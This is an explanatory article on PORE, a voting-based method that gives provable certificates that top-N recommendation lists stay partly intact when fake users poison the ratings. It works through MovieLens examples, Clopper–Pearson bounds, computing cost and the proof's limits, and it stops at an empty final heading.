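# Provable robustness certificates for recommender systems against fake users

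## Fake users, top-N lists and what a certificate promises

A recommender system picks from a large catalogue the few items, such as films, books, products or videos, that it predicts a particular person will want. Most such systems learn from their users' behaviour, and almost anyone can become a user. A seller who wants more customers, or a rival who wants to make a shop's recommendations worse, can therefore register accounts and use them to submit ratings that the system will learn from. Security researchers call this data poisoning; an older name is a shilling attack. Fake users are the accounts an attacker controls and uses to submit ratings that change what other people see. *Robust Recommender System*, a survey by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), cites a 2018 New York Times report on the market for fake YouTube views.

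A robustness certificate is a proof that at least r items from a chosen set will stay in the list a given user sees, whatever ratings up to e fake users submit. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe their method, PORE, as the first for building recommenders with such a proof. PORE trains many recommenders on random subsets of the users and combines their recommendations by vote.

### The rating matrix and two ways to read it

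A recommender system starts with a rating matrix, which has one row per user and one column per item. Each cell holds the score that the user gave the item, often from 1 to 5, with 0 for "not rated". Many platforms record clicks or purchases instead of ratings, so each cell holds only a 1 or a 0. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), an attack paper, uses this binary form because it is common in practice. The system uses the matrix to compute a score for every item a user has not rated, then shows the user the N items with the highest scores, called the user's top-N list.

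Two algorithms for computing the scores matter for what follows. One is item-based recommendation, which Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues (2001) described and tested in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*. It first measures how similar each pair of items is, using only who rated them and what ratings they gave. It then scores an unrated item by adding up the user's own ratings of other items, each multiplied by that item's similarity to the unrated one. Sarwar and colleagues also divided by the sum of the similarities to keep the result on the rating scale. Microsoft's Recommenders library, from which Jia and colleagues took their implementations, skips the division by default and uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of users who rated both items divided by the number who rated at least one of them.

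*BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2009) introduced Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which trains a recommender directly to put items in the right order instead of relying on accurate scores to produce that order. It learns from comparisons between items. If a user has bought or viewed item i but not item j, BPR assumes that the user prefers i to j. In the usual version, each user and each item has a short vector of numbers, and the score x(u, i) is the dot product of the vectors for user u and item i. Training adjusts the vectors to maximize the sum of ln σ(x(u, i) − x(u, j)) over all such comparisons, minus a penalty for large numbers in the vectors. Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Rendle and colleagues assume that users act independently of one another, but all users share the item vectors. An attacker can therefore use a fake user's comparisons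 to change the vectors that determine everyone else's list.

### How one added row changes someone else's list

Jia and colleagues use a rating matrix small enough to check by hand in their conference slides. Four genuine users have rated some of five items, and the last row belongs to a fake user.

| | i1 | i2 | i3 | i4 | i5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| u2 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
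| u3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| u4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| u5 (fake) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose an item-based recommender uses Jaccard similarity and recommends one item to each user. User u1 has rated i1, i2 and i3 but not i4 or i5, so the system will recommend i4 or i5. Without the fake row, the similarity of i5 to i1, i2 and i3 is 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4, so i5 scores 5 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/3 + 5 × 1/4 = 3.83 for u1. Of the items u1 has rated, only i3 shares a rater with i4. Their similarity is 1/3, so i4 scores 5 × 1/3 = 1.67, and the system recommends i5.

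A new user, u5, now rates i2, i3 and i4. The similarity of i4 to i3 rises to 1/2, and its similarity to i2 rises from zero to 1/4. The similarities of i5 to i2 and i3 fall to 1/4 and 1/5, because u5 rated both but not i5. The new scores are 3.50 for i4 and 3.25 for i5, so u1 sees i4 instead, even though nobody changed u1's account or ratings. Adding u5 also switches u3's recommendation from i1 to i2, while u2 and u4 keep theirs.

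### Why tests on known attacks were not enough

One fake user among four genuine ones is a much larger share than an attacker would have on realistic data. With a smaller share, the attacker has to choose the ratings more carefully. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) formulated this choice as an optimisation problem of finding the ratings that maximise a target item's hit ratio, the fraction of genuine users whose top-N lists contain it. The exact problem is NP-hard in general, so they approximated it. On data from the review site Yelp, adding 0.5% fake users put a randomly chosen item into the lists of 150 times more genuine users than before.

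Even 1% of a large platform's users is a great many accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that can work with fewer. It first promotes a "trigger" item that already suits the intended audience, and ties the real target to the trigger by having fake users interact with both. The attack had an effect with fake users at 0.05% of the user base, or 500 accounts on a platform with a million users, whereas earlier attacks had needed about 1%. The effect at that level was modest. In one test on Amazon book data, the target reached the top 20 for 0.38% of users, while the closest comparable attack reached none.

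The obvious defence is to find and delete the fake users, assuming their ratings look different from genuine ones. This works until attackers take it into account. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier that worked against older attacks but missed a large fraction of their own fake users. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) built a detector that caught the fake users of existing attacks but classified about 30% of those from their new attack as genuine. Even with the detector in place, the new attack was more effective than the older ones.

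Attackers and defenders have since begun using language models and written text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes LoRec, a defence that uses a language model to estimate how suspicious each user looks and gives suspicious users less weight in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) argues that fake profiles made only of numbers are too easy to spot, so its attack adds plausible reviews to them. Adversarial training hardens the recommender instead of filtering its users, but it has the same weakness as detection, because good results against existing attacks do not guarantee protection against new ones.

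Jia and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse game and say they want a proof in order to end it. Tests show only that a defence withstands the attacks tried, whereas a certificate covers every possible set of ratings within the budget, including ones nobody has thought of. It also covers the optimal attack, which Fang and colleagues could only approximate, so the performance it guarantees may well be lower than what any real attack would leave.

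### What the attacker may do

PORE's guarantee covers any attack within its threat model, in which the attacker may add at most e rows to the rating matrix. Each new row may contain any ratings on any number of items. The attacker knows all genuine ratings, the algorithm and its parameters, but cannot change the genuine rows. If M is the clean matrix, then L(M, e) denotes the set of all poisoned matrices M′ that can result, and "any attack" means any member of that set.

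This attacker is stronger than those in the attack literature. Fang et al. and Huang et al. both limit how many items a fake user rates, because an account with a huge number of ratings is easy to spot. Mao et al. assume an attacker who sees only part of the data and does not know the algorithm. *Spattack* (2025), a paper on poisoning recommenders whose training data stay on users' devices, criticises earlier attacks for assuming access to the complete interaction history, which is often unrealistic.

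That is a fair complaint about an attack design. A proof of robustness, however, can safely assume an unrealistically strong attacker, because a guarantee that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less. The stronger assumption does make the certified r smaller. In the smallest dataset that Jia and colleagues use, a single fake user may rate all 1,682 films, equal to 1.7% of the number of genuine ratings, whereas the average genuine user rated 106. They suggest limiting the number of ratings per fake user as one way to get stronger certificates.

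Huang and colleagues describe profile pollution, in which an attacker tricks genuine users' browsers into adding false entries to the users' histories. The certificate does not cover this attack because it changes genuine users' rows.

### The (e, r) guarantee

Fix a user u and any set of items I_u. Write A(M′, u) for the top-N list that algorithm A gives this user after training on the matrix M′. The algorithm is (e, r)-provably robust for u if

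min over all M′ in L(M, e) of |I_u ∩ A(M′, u)| ≥ r.

Even under the worst attack with at most e fake users, the list still contains at least r items from I_u. Jia and colleagues call r the certified intersection size. It varies by user and cannot exceed N or the number of items in I_u. It also cannot grow as e grows, since an attacker with five fake accounts can use only three of them. A guarantee with r = 0 is useless because it always holds.

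The definition does not specify the set I_u, which is usually chosen in one of two ways. The first is the list that the user would get without any attack. Then r is the number of the N recommendations that no attacker can remove, so at most N − r can change. The second is a set of held-out items. Jia and colleagues set aside a random 25% of each user's ratings, train on the other 75%, and check how many of the held-out items are recommended. They describe these as items the user is really interested in, but the split draws on everything the user rated, so it can include films the user gave one star.

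With the clean list as I_u, r measures how many recommendations stay the same under attack, whereas with the held-out items it measures how many relevant items are still recommended. If a recommender shows a user ten films of no interest and no attack can change them, r is 10 with the clean list and zero with the held-out items. If an attack replaces good recommendations with others that are just as good, r can be lower with the clean list than with the held-out items.

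### From r to certified precision, recall and F1

With the held-out items as I_u, the guarantee gives certified lower bounds on the standard measures of recommendation quality. Precision is the fraction of items in the top-N list that are held-out items, recall is the fraction of held-out items that appear in the list, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. For a user with h held-out items, precision is at least r/N, recall is at least r/h and F1 is at least 2r/(h + N) under every attack within the budget.

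Suppose a recommendation list has N = 10 items, a user has h = 20 held-out items, and the certificate is r = 3 for some number e of fake users. Certified precision is then 3/10 = 0.3, certified recall is 3/20 = 0.15, and certified F1 is 6/30 = 0.2.

On the smallest dataset, Jia and colleagues measured a precision of 0.33 for an ordinary item-based recommender with lists of ten and no attacker. A certified precision of 0.3 may look low, but it would be close to what that recommender achieves without an attack. Recall is also limited by the length of the list, since ten recommendations can cover at most half of twenty held-out items.

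Published figures are averages over all genuine users, so a certified precision of 0.15 could mean 0.15 for every user, or 0.3 for half of them and no guarantee for the rest.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack tries to make recommendations worse in general, while a targeted attack tries to promote or demote particular items. PORE's certificate addresses untargeted attacks. If r = 7 of a user's ten recommendations are certain to survive, the general damage is limited, but an attacker could still promote a product in one of the other three places.

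The attacks above by Fang, Huang, Mao and their colleagues are all promotion attacks. They show that fake users can change recommendation lists with little effort, but they don't measure the harm that an untargeted certificate limits. According to *Spattack*, targeted attacks are typically more harmful in practice because they can go unnoticed. Jia and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work, but state that a certificate against them would have to give an upper bound on the number of genuine users who see the promoted item.

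### The MovieLens datasets

Jia and colleagues computed their certificates on film ratings from MovieLens, an online recommendation service whose data the research group GroupLens publishes. They used three releases, each named after its approximate number of ratings. GroupLens' *ml 10m README* gives the exact counts for the largest release and states that every user in it had rated at least 20 films. GroupLens' *MovieLens 32M* (2024) came out after PORE and is included only for scale. The last two columns convert the attack sizes discussed above into numbers of accounts.

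| Dataset | Users | Films | Ratings | 1% of users | 0.05% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 943 | 1,682 | about 100,000 | 9 | less than 1 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3,952 | 1,000,209 | 60 | 3 |
| MovieLens-10M | 71,567 | 10,681 | 10,000,054 | 716 | 36 |
| MovieLens 32M | 200,948 | 87,585 | 32 million | 2,009 | 100 |

These populations are small compared with a commercial platform's, and a certificate against e fake users is hard to interpret without the number of genuine users. Mao and colleagues also ran attacks on MovieLens-1M, where their two budgets of 0.05% and 0.1% of users come to three and six fake accounts. Under the older 1% rule of thumb, a certificate would have to hold at e = 60.

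## How PORE samples users, trains and votes, and what this costs

When fake users are a small share of a platform, a small random group of users will often contain none of them. The attacker then cannot influence a recommender trained only on that group. PORE therefore trains each recommender on a random group and combines their recommendations by vote.

### The procedure

1. Pick s of the n users at random, all different, and take their rows of the rating matrix.
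2. Train a recommender on those rows and nothing else.
3. For each user in the sample, give one vote to each of the N′ items that this recommender ranks highest.
4. Repeat these steps with new samples until there are T recommenders.
5. Show each user the N items with the most votes.

Jia and colleagues call the T recommenders base recommenders. By default they set N′ = 1 and N = 10, so each base recommender recommends one film to each user in its sample, and the user sees the ten films with the most votes. Their other defaults are T = 100,000, with s = 200 on MovieLens-100k and s = 500 on MovieLens-1M.

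In their slides, Jia and colleagues run the procedure on the small matrix that contains the fake user u5, using samples of two users. A dash in the table means the user was not in the sample.

| Users in the sample | Vote for u1 | Vote for u2 | Vote for u3 | Vote for u4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u2, u4 | – | i5 | – | i3 |
| u1, u3 | i5 | – | i1 | – |
| u2, u3 | – | i5 | i1 | – |
| u3, u5 (fake) | – | – | i2 | – |
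| **Recommendation** | i5 | i5 | i1 | i3 |

Only the last base recommender learned from the fake user's ratings. It votes to recommend item i2 to u3, but the other two that had u3 in their samples vote for i1, so PORE recommends i1. A single recommender trained on all five rows would have recommended i2 to u3 instead.

PORE works with any base algorithm, and could even pick one at random from several for each sample. But it has to combine the results by counting votes, because its proof depends on them. The winning teams in the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings, instead combined many recommenders by blending their predicted scores.

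Jia and colleagues found about the same certified F1 scores on MovieLens-100k whether they drew users with or without replacement. With replacement, 200 draws from the 943 users give about 180 different people.

### Why no item probability can exceed s/n

A base recommender casts no votes for users outside its sample. Jia and colleagues adopt this rule because many recommenders can only make recommendations for users in their training data. BPR, for example, has no vector for a user outside that data.

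The rule puts a ceiling on the item probability, which is

p_i = Pr(i ∈ A(X, u)).

Here X is a random sample of s rows, and A(X, u) is the set of N′ items that a recommender trained on X picks for user u. The set is empty if u is not in X. Since u is in X with probability s/n, p_i cannot exceed s/n, even if every recommender trained on a sample containing u picks item i for u. This limit is 200/943 = 0.212 on MovieLens-100k and 500/6,040 = 0.083 on MovieLens-1M.

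A fixed number of votes is also divided among a user's items, because their probabilities add up to N′ × s/n. If ten films get equal shares of a user's votes on MovieLens-100k, each has an item probability of only 0.021.

Small probabilities don't make the recommendations worse, because only the order of the items matters. But they make certification take a lot of computation, because PORE has to measure small differences between small numbers.

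An item-based recommender could work without the rule that a model votes only for users in its training sample. To make recommendations, it needs only a table of item similarities and the user's own ratings, so a model trained on 200 people could vote for all 943 and supply almost five times as many votes. But PORE's proof uses this rule, so the calculation of r would have to change.

### Accuracy when nobody attacks

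Each base recommender on MovieLens-1M learns from a small fraction of the users, which could make recommendations worse. Jia and colleagues compared PORE with a single recommender trained on the whole matrix, using lists of ten items and no fake users. Each cell below gives the single recommender's result first and PORE's second.

| Dataset and base algorithm | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
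| MovieLens-100k, item-based | 0.331 → 0.333 | 0.176 → 0.178 | 0.194 → 0.196 |
| MovieLens-100k, BPR | 0.350 → 0.352 | 0.182 → 0.173 | 0.199 → 0.193 |
| MovieLens-1M, item-based | 0.270 → 0.263 | 0.104 → 0.104 | 0.128 → 0.126 |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 0.324 → 0.363 | 0.118 → 0.119 | 0.145 → 0.152 |

Voting barely reduces accuracy here, and in one case precision is 12% higher with it. These runs used s = 300 and s = 1,000, which are larger than the defaults, but Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy without an attack for the other sample sizes they tried.

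PORE slightly raises BPR's precision on MovieLens-100k but lowers its recall. Each correct recommendation adds the same amount to precision, but adds more to recall when the user has few held-out films. PORE must therefore have gained correct recommendations for users with many held-out films and lost some for users with few, who have generally rated fewer films.

The item-based baseline is standard. Its precision and recall on MovieLens-100k match, to six decimal places, those of Microsoft's Simple Algorithm for Recommendation (SAR) in a benchmark reproduced in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Part of the 12% gain over BPR may reflect a weak baseline, since Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) say in *Revisiting BPR* that many studies overlook the details of implementing it. Some of the gain may also be real, because BPR starts from random vectors and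 trains on randomly chosen comparisons, and a vote among many models would average out some of that noise.

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), a paper on certificates for models that learn from graphs, reran PORE with SAR on MovieLens-100k. With no fake users, it measured a precision of 0.203, compared with 0.333 in the original. The gap is probably due to a different data split rather than a failure to replicate. The rerun trained on 85% of the ratings instead of 75%, which left 15% held out instead of 25%. With 40% fewer held-out films to match, a precision of 0.333 would fall to about 0.20. Recall, which adjusts for the number of held-out films, was 0.170, close to the original 0.178.

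### Estimating probabilities from a limited number of votes

To know the item probabilities exactly, PORE would have to train a recommender on every possible group of s users. For 200 out of 943 users, there are roughly 10^210 such groups. PORE instead trains recommenders on T of these groups and calculates how far the resulting estimates could be from the exact probabilities.

Let T_i be the number of base recommenders that pick item i for a given user. If the samples are independent, T_i follows a binomial distribution with T trials and success probability p_i. The Clopper–Pearson method uses this count to compute bounds on p_i. The lower bound is the smallest value of p_i for which the probability of a count of T_i or more is at least some small allowed error. The upper bound is the largest value of p_i for which the probability of a count of T_i or fewer is at least that error.

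PORE computes a lower bound for each item in I_u, the items whose place on the list it is meant to certify, and an upper bound for every other item, because those might displace items in I_u.

Each bound has a small chance of being wrong, and there is one for every combination of user and item. With m items, that makes n × m bounds, or about 1.6 million on MovieLens-100k. PORE uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total allowed error α equally among them. The formulas are

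lower bound = Beta(α/(nm); T_i, T − T_i + 1)

upper bound = Beta(1 − α/(nm); T_i + 1, T − T_i)

where Beta(β; a, b) is the β-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. Jia and colleagues print the parameters of the lower bound in both formulas. This appears to be a slip, because the upper bound is then undefined for an item with no votes.

With α = 0.001, the chance that at least one user's certified r is wrong is at most one in a thousand. This risk comes only from random sampling, not from anything the attacker does.

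Suppose a film on MovieLens-100k gets 2,000 of the 100,000 possible votes for some user. The best estimate of its item probability is then 0.02, but PORE uses a lower bound of 0.0174 if the film is in I_u and an upper bound of 0.0228 if it is a competitor.

### Items that no base recommender picks

An item with no votes at all might still have a small item probability, and PORE has to allow for that. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no votes in T samples is (1 − p)^T. Setting this equal to the allowed error α/(nm) gives the upper bound

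1 − (α/(nm))^(1/T).

On MovieLens-100k the allowed error per bound is 0.001/(943 × 1,682), or 6.3 × 10^−10. With T = 100,000 the upper bound is 0.0002, a thousandth of the highest possible item probability.

Jia and colleagues also ran PORE on MovieLens-10M, with item-based base recommenders and s = 5,000. They cut T to 1,000 because each base recommender takes more computation to train on the larger dataset. The table shows how much difference this makes.

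| Dataset | s | T | Highest possible item probability (s/n) | Samples that include a given user, on average | Upper bound for an item with no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 200 | 100,000 | 0.212 | 21,200 | 0.0002 |
| MovieLens-1M | 500 | 100,000 | 0.083 | 8,280 | 0.0002 |
| MovieLens-10M | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.070 | 70 | 0.027 |

On MovieLens-10M, PORE's upper bound on the item probability of a film with no votes is 0.027, more than a third of the maximum possible value. For every user, thousands of films receive no votes.

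For comparison, suppose a user is in 70 samples and all 70 votes go to the same film. The lower bound for that film is also about 0.027. To certify that the film will stay in the list, PORE has to show that the film's probability is higher than its competitors', and even a unanimous vote is barely enough. Certifying two films for the same user would take around 140 votes, twice as many as the user is likely to have.

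With the stated settings and the standard bounds, PORE could certify at most one of the ten recommendations for practically any user in this run, so certified precision could not exceed 0.1. Jia and colleagues conclude from the run that PORE is applicable to a large dataset and can still derive guarantees, which is true in principle, but the guarantees here must be weak. This is only partly due to the size of the dataset, because the number of base recommenders also matters. With about 39,000 of them instead of 1,000, the upper bound for an item with no votes would fall to 1% of the maximum item probability.

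### How T and α affect the certificate

Jia and colleagues found that a larger T raises certified precision, recall and F1 but leaves ordinary accuracy about the same. For items with many votes, the gap between estimate and bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the gap takes four times as many models. For items with no votes, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

A larger α also gives higher certified values because it allows more error, but once α is small its exact value hardly matters, because the bounds depend on the logarithm of the allowed error. On MovieLens-100k, cutting α from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the upper bound for an item with no votes by only 11%.

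The correction over users keeps the chance that any of the n users' certificates is wrong below α, which is stricter than some purposes require. A platform that only wants to report average certified precision could instead allow a 0.001 chance of error for each user separately. The reported average would then be too high by at most 0.001 in expectation. The upper bound for an item with no votes would fall by about a third on MovieLens-100k and from 0.027 to 0.016 on MovieLens-10M.

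Better statistical methods can also save some computation. PORE's defaults of α = 0.001 and T = 100,000 are typical of randomized smoothing, which certifies a model by running it on many random variations of its input. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that Clopper–Pearson bounds are wider than necessary and that adding a random element makes them as tight as possible. PORE would gain little from this change. For an item with no votes on MovieLens-100k, the bound would fall by about 5% on average.

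Voráček's other proposal, which could save more, is to stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear instead of fixing the number of samples in advance. It uses a confidence sequence, whose bounds stay valid however often one checks them. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, deciding whether a classifier was robust to a given amount of noise took about 530 to 2,200 samples on average, depending on the amount. An earlier adaptive method needed about 2,000 to 4,600.

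Stopping early would probably save PORE less computation than it saves an image classifier. An image classifier can stop sampling as soon as it has settled one image, but each PORE base recommender votes for hundreds or thousands of users at once. PORE would have to keep training base recommenders until it had settled the hardest user, or the platform would have to leave some users uncertified. The differences to detect are also small. A film with an item probability of 0.02 on MovieLens-100k needs about 24,000 base recommenders before its lower bound reaches 0.015.

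### The training load

Jia and colleagues timed PORE on the two smaller datasets and found that training time grows in proportion to both s and T, and that item-based recommenders train faster than BPR. Each base recommender trains on a fraction s/n of the users, so T of them process as much data as T × s/n ordinary recommenders trained on the full matrix.

This is the same number as in the fifth column of the table above. PORE does about 21,200 times the work of one ordinary recommender on MovieLens-100k, 8,280 times on MovieLens-1M and 70 times on MovieLens-10M. The ratio is lowest on MovieLens-10M, the largest dataset, because that run collected so few votes. When N′ = 1, each user gets one vote for each sample that includes them, so cutting T × s/n to save money cuts the votes per user by the same factor.

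The count probably understates the computation for item-based recommenders, because some of it depends on the number of items and does not shrink with the sample. On MovieLens-10M, for example, each base recommender needs its own full table of similarities, which covers 57 million pairs of films.

If an ordinary recommender takes one second to train, 21,200 times the work takes about six hours, and if it takes one hour, the total is 2.4 years. The base recommenders don't depend on each other, so a platform can train them in parallel. A thousand machines would finish the 2.4 years of work in about 21 hours, but the platform would still have to pay for the same amount of computing. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* names computing load as the drawback of randomized smoothing in general and suggests replacing the random samples with fixed ones.

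The rest of the procedure uses few resources compared with training. Once a base recommender has voted, the platform can delete it and keep only the vote counts. To find r for a user, PORE runs a binary search over the possible values, which takes about five checks for a list of ten. The same vote counts work for any number of fake users e and any list length N, so one round of training gives certificates for all of these settings, but a different sample size s requires a new round.

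### Few models to recommend, many to certify

A platform can run PORE with fewer than 100,000 models. Accuracy without an attack barely depends on the number of models, T, so Jia and colleagues conclude that a small T is enough for good recommendations. They use a large T to show the certificates.

In practice, T cannot be too small. With N′ = 1, a user's samples have to produce votes for at least ten different films to fill a list of ten, and users who are in no sample get no recommendations. With 100 base recommenders on MovieLens-10M, about 50 users would get none. With 1,000 on MovieLens-100k, each user would be in about 212 samples, which makes both problems much less likely.

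A platform could therefore make its daily recommendations from a small vote and train the models for a large vote only occasionally, to calculate r. This would take much less computation, but the proof does not fully cover it. The certificate applies to the list that a vote among all possible samples would produce, whereas users see the list produced by the T votes actually cast. If two items have nearly the same probability, a small vote can easily rank them in the wrong order, and an item that the certificate protects could drop off the list by chance.

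The certified classifier in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* abstains when it has too few votes to be confident of the winner, and it abstains less often as the number of samples grows. PORE instead ranks the items by the votes it has, however close they are. A large T makes ranking mistakes rarer, so it has some value for the daily recommendations too.

### Retraining as ratings arrive

A certificate applies to one rating matrix, and on a working platform that matrix changes all the time. When one user adds a rating, only the base recommenders whose samples include that user become out of date. On MovieLens-100k with s = 200, that is 21% of them, so the platform could keep the rest.

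The saving disappears quickly as more users become active. Once 20 of the 943 users have rated something new, fewer than 1% of the base recommenders are still up to date. With the smaller samples used on MovieLens-10M, which each contain 7% of the users, about 23% would still be up to date after 20 users had been active, but 20 is a tiny fraction of that dataset's users. A platform with many active users would have to retrain almost all its base recommenders for each new certificate.

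New users are easier to add. For each existing sample, the platform can use probability s/(n + 1) to decide whether to replace a randomly chosen member with the new user, then retrain only the models whose samples changed. Every sample is then still a random group of s users from the enlarged population.

Certifying more often also makes an error more likely. If a platform draws new samples and certifies all its users every day with α = 0.001, the probability that at least one certificate is wrong during a year can be as high as 31%. The platform can bring the yearly risk down to 0.001 by dividing α by 365. On MovieLens-100k, this would raise the upper bound for an item with no votes from 0.00021 to 0.00027.

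## Why the votes survive an attack, and how many fake users the proof can bear

Fake users can influence only the base recommenders whose samples include them. PORE therefore proves robustness by counting how many votes those models could change and checking whether that is enough to remove a given item from the recommendation list.

### Votes that fake users cannot reach

Suppose an attacker adds e fake users to n genuine ones. PORE now draws each sample of s users from n + e accounts. The probability that a sample contains no fake user is the overlap probability

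q = C(n, s) / C(n + e, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b users from a. This is roughly (1 − s/n)^e, because each fake user stays out of a sample with a probability of about 1 − s/n. On MovieLens-100k with s = 200, q is 0.788 for one fake user, 0.621 for two, 0.490 for three and 0.094 for ten.

After the attack, all groups of s genuine users are still equally likely to be sampled. The samples without fake users therefore have exactly the same distribution as before, and so do the votes of the models trained on them. A model is spoiled if its sample contains at least one fake user. The proof holds however spoiled models vote.

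### How far one item can fall or rise

Let p_i be the item probability of item i for user u without an attack, and p′_i the same under attack. The unspoiled models make up a fraction q of all models and vote as before. At worst, no spoiled model votes for item i, so

p′_i ≥ q × p_i.

This is the bound for the items in I_u, the set that the certificate protects. For a rival item j outside that set, the worst case is that every spoiled model votes for it. But a model can vote for u only if u is in its sample. The probability of that is s/(n + e) for all samples together, and unspoiled samples account for q × s/n of it. What remains is the spoiled part,

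g = s/(n + e) − q × s/n,

so p′_j ≤ q × p_j + g. With one fake user on MovieLens-100k, g is 0.045 out of a total of 0.212, which means that a single fake user spoils 21% of the votes for u.

Jia and colleagues derive these bounds from a variant of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. They use it to identify the worst algorithm consistent with the known item probabilities. To find this algorithm, they sort the possible samples by how much more likely the attack makes them. The worst algorithm for item i recommends i on the samples whose probability rose least, and the worst algorithm for its rival j recommends j on those whose probability rose most.

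In PORE, there are only two kinds of samples to sort, those with only genuine users and those with at least one fake user. The attack multiplies the probability of every all-genuine sample by the same factor q, and samples with a fake user could not occur before the attack. The worst-case algorithm therefore always recommends the rival and never item i on samples with a fake user, which gives the same result as the simple count above.

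### From votes to places on the list

Jia and colleagues argue by contraposition, assuming that the guarantee fails and working out what must follow. If fewer than r items from I_u are on the poisoned list, at least N − r + 1 of its N items are rivals from outside I_u. At least one of the r strongest items in I_u must also be missing, and each of those rivals must have at least as many votes as the missing item.

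An attacker who wants to leave fewer than eight protected items on a list of ten must therefore lift at least three rivals to the level of the eighth strongest protected item. If the proof rules this out, r is at least 8.

The bound for a single rival ignores this difficulty, because it gives every spoiled vote to the same item. Several rivals cannot all receive all the spoiled votes. Each spoiled model casts only N′ votes for user u, so any c rivals together gain at most N′ × g. The weakest of them cannot end up above their average, which gives the joint bound

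smallest p′_j among c rivals ≤ (q × P_c + N′ × g) / c,

where P_c is the sum of their item probabilities before the attack.

### The full condition

Dividing everything by q puts the condition in terms of the original item probabilities, which PORE can estimate without seeing an attack. The spoiled part becomes

σ = g/q = (s/(n + e))/q − s/n.

Now take the N − r + 1 strongest rivals and order them from weakest to strongest. Let p_v be the item probability of the weakest, and let P_c be the sum for the c weakest. Theorem 1 guarantees that at least r items from I_u stay on the list if the r-th strongest item in I_u has an item probability greater than the smaller of

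- p_v + σ, and
- the lowest value of (P_c + N′ × σ)/c for c from 1 to N − r + 1.

In practice, PORE uses its confidence bounds instead of the exact probabilities. The theorem also rounds probabilities to multiples of 1/C(n, s), which makes no practical difference.

Suppose ten films on MovieLens-100k share a user's votes equally, so each has an item probability of 0.0212, and I_u consists of those ten films. With one fake user, σ is 0.057. A single rival film with no votes could gain all of that and overtake any of the ten. Two rival films could gain 0.028 each, which is still enough, but three could gain only 0.019 each, which is too little. An attacker can therefore replace at most two of the ten films, so r = 8. With two fake users r falls to 4, and with three it falls to zero.

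*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) used a similar joint bound earlier, in image recognition. It certifies classifiers that assign several labels to a picture. To do so, it adds random noise to the picture many times and counts the resulting labels. On VOC 2007, a set of photographs, joint bounds raised certified precision from 23.6% to 31.3% for a fixed limit on how much an attacker could alter each picture.

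PORE uses joint bounds only for rivals, whereas MultiGuard also uses them for the correct labels. In PORE, the lower bound q × p_i is proportional to p_i, so averaging it over several protected items cannot exceed the bound for the strongest of them. With MultiGuard's noise, the lower bound grows more than proportionally with the probability, so treating several labels as one can give a better bound.

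### Finding r

As r increases, the left side of the condition never rises, because it refers to a weaker protected item, and the right side never falls, because the attacker needs fewer rivals. So if the condition fails for some r, it fails for every larger r, and PORE can use binary search.

In the example with one fake user, the search tries r = 6 and 8, which both pass, and then 9, which fails, leaving 8. A last check covers the case where even r = 1 fails and the answer is zero. The pseudocode that Jia and colleagues print appears to run this check on the value tried most recently. Here that is 9, so the search would wrongly return zero. An implementation should instead check the value left at the end of the search, which is 8 here.

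### The best case on MovieLens

Theorem 1 also shows how strong a certificate could ever be. With N′ = 1, a user's item probabilities add up to at most s/n, so the r-th strongest protected item cannot exceed s/(n × r). It reaches that value only if r films share all the votes equally and no rival has any. Ignoring sampling error, the condition becomes

s/(n × r) > σ/(N − r + 1).

This simplifies to r < (N + 1) × w, where w = q × (n + e)/n. The clean share, w, is the fraction of samples including user u that contain no fake user.

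The table gives the results for MovieLens-100k with n = 943, s = 200, N = 10 and N′ = 1. They follow from the theorem and are not measurements.

| Fake users (e) | σ | Clean share (w) | (N + 1) × w | Most items PORE can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.789 | 8.68 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.623 | 6.85 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 5.41 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.334 | 0.388 | 4.27 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.480 | 0.307 | 3.37 | 3 |
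| 10 | 2.029 | 0.095 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 11 | 2.620 | 0.075 | 0.82 | 0 |

(σ can exceed 1 because it is a probability divided by q.)

At these settings, the proof cannot certify all ten recommendations for any MovieLens-100k user against even one fake user. With eleven fake users, equal to 1.2% of the number of genuine users, no user has any guarantee, no matter how closely the base recommenders agree.

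On MovieLens-1M with s = 500, the limit is 27 fake users, or 0.45% of the number of genuine users (6,040). At best, PORE could certify all ten items against one fake user, eight items against three fake users, and six items against six. Mao and colleagues used the last two attack sizes on this dataset. PORE could not certify any items against 60 fake users, the traditional 1%.

### Why the classifier proof fails here

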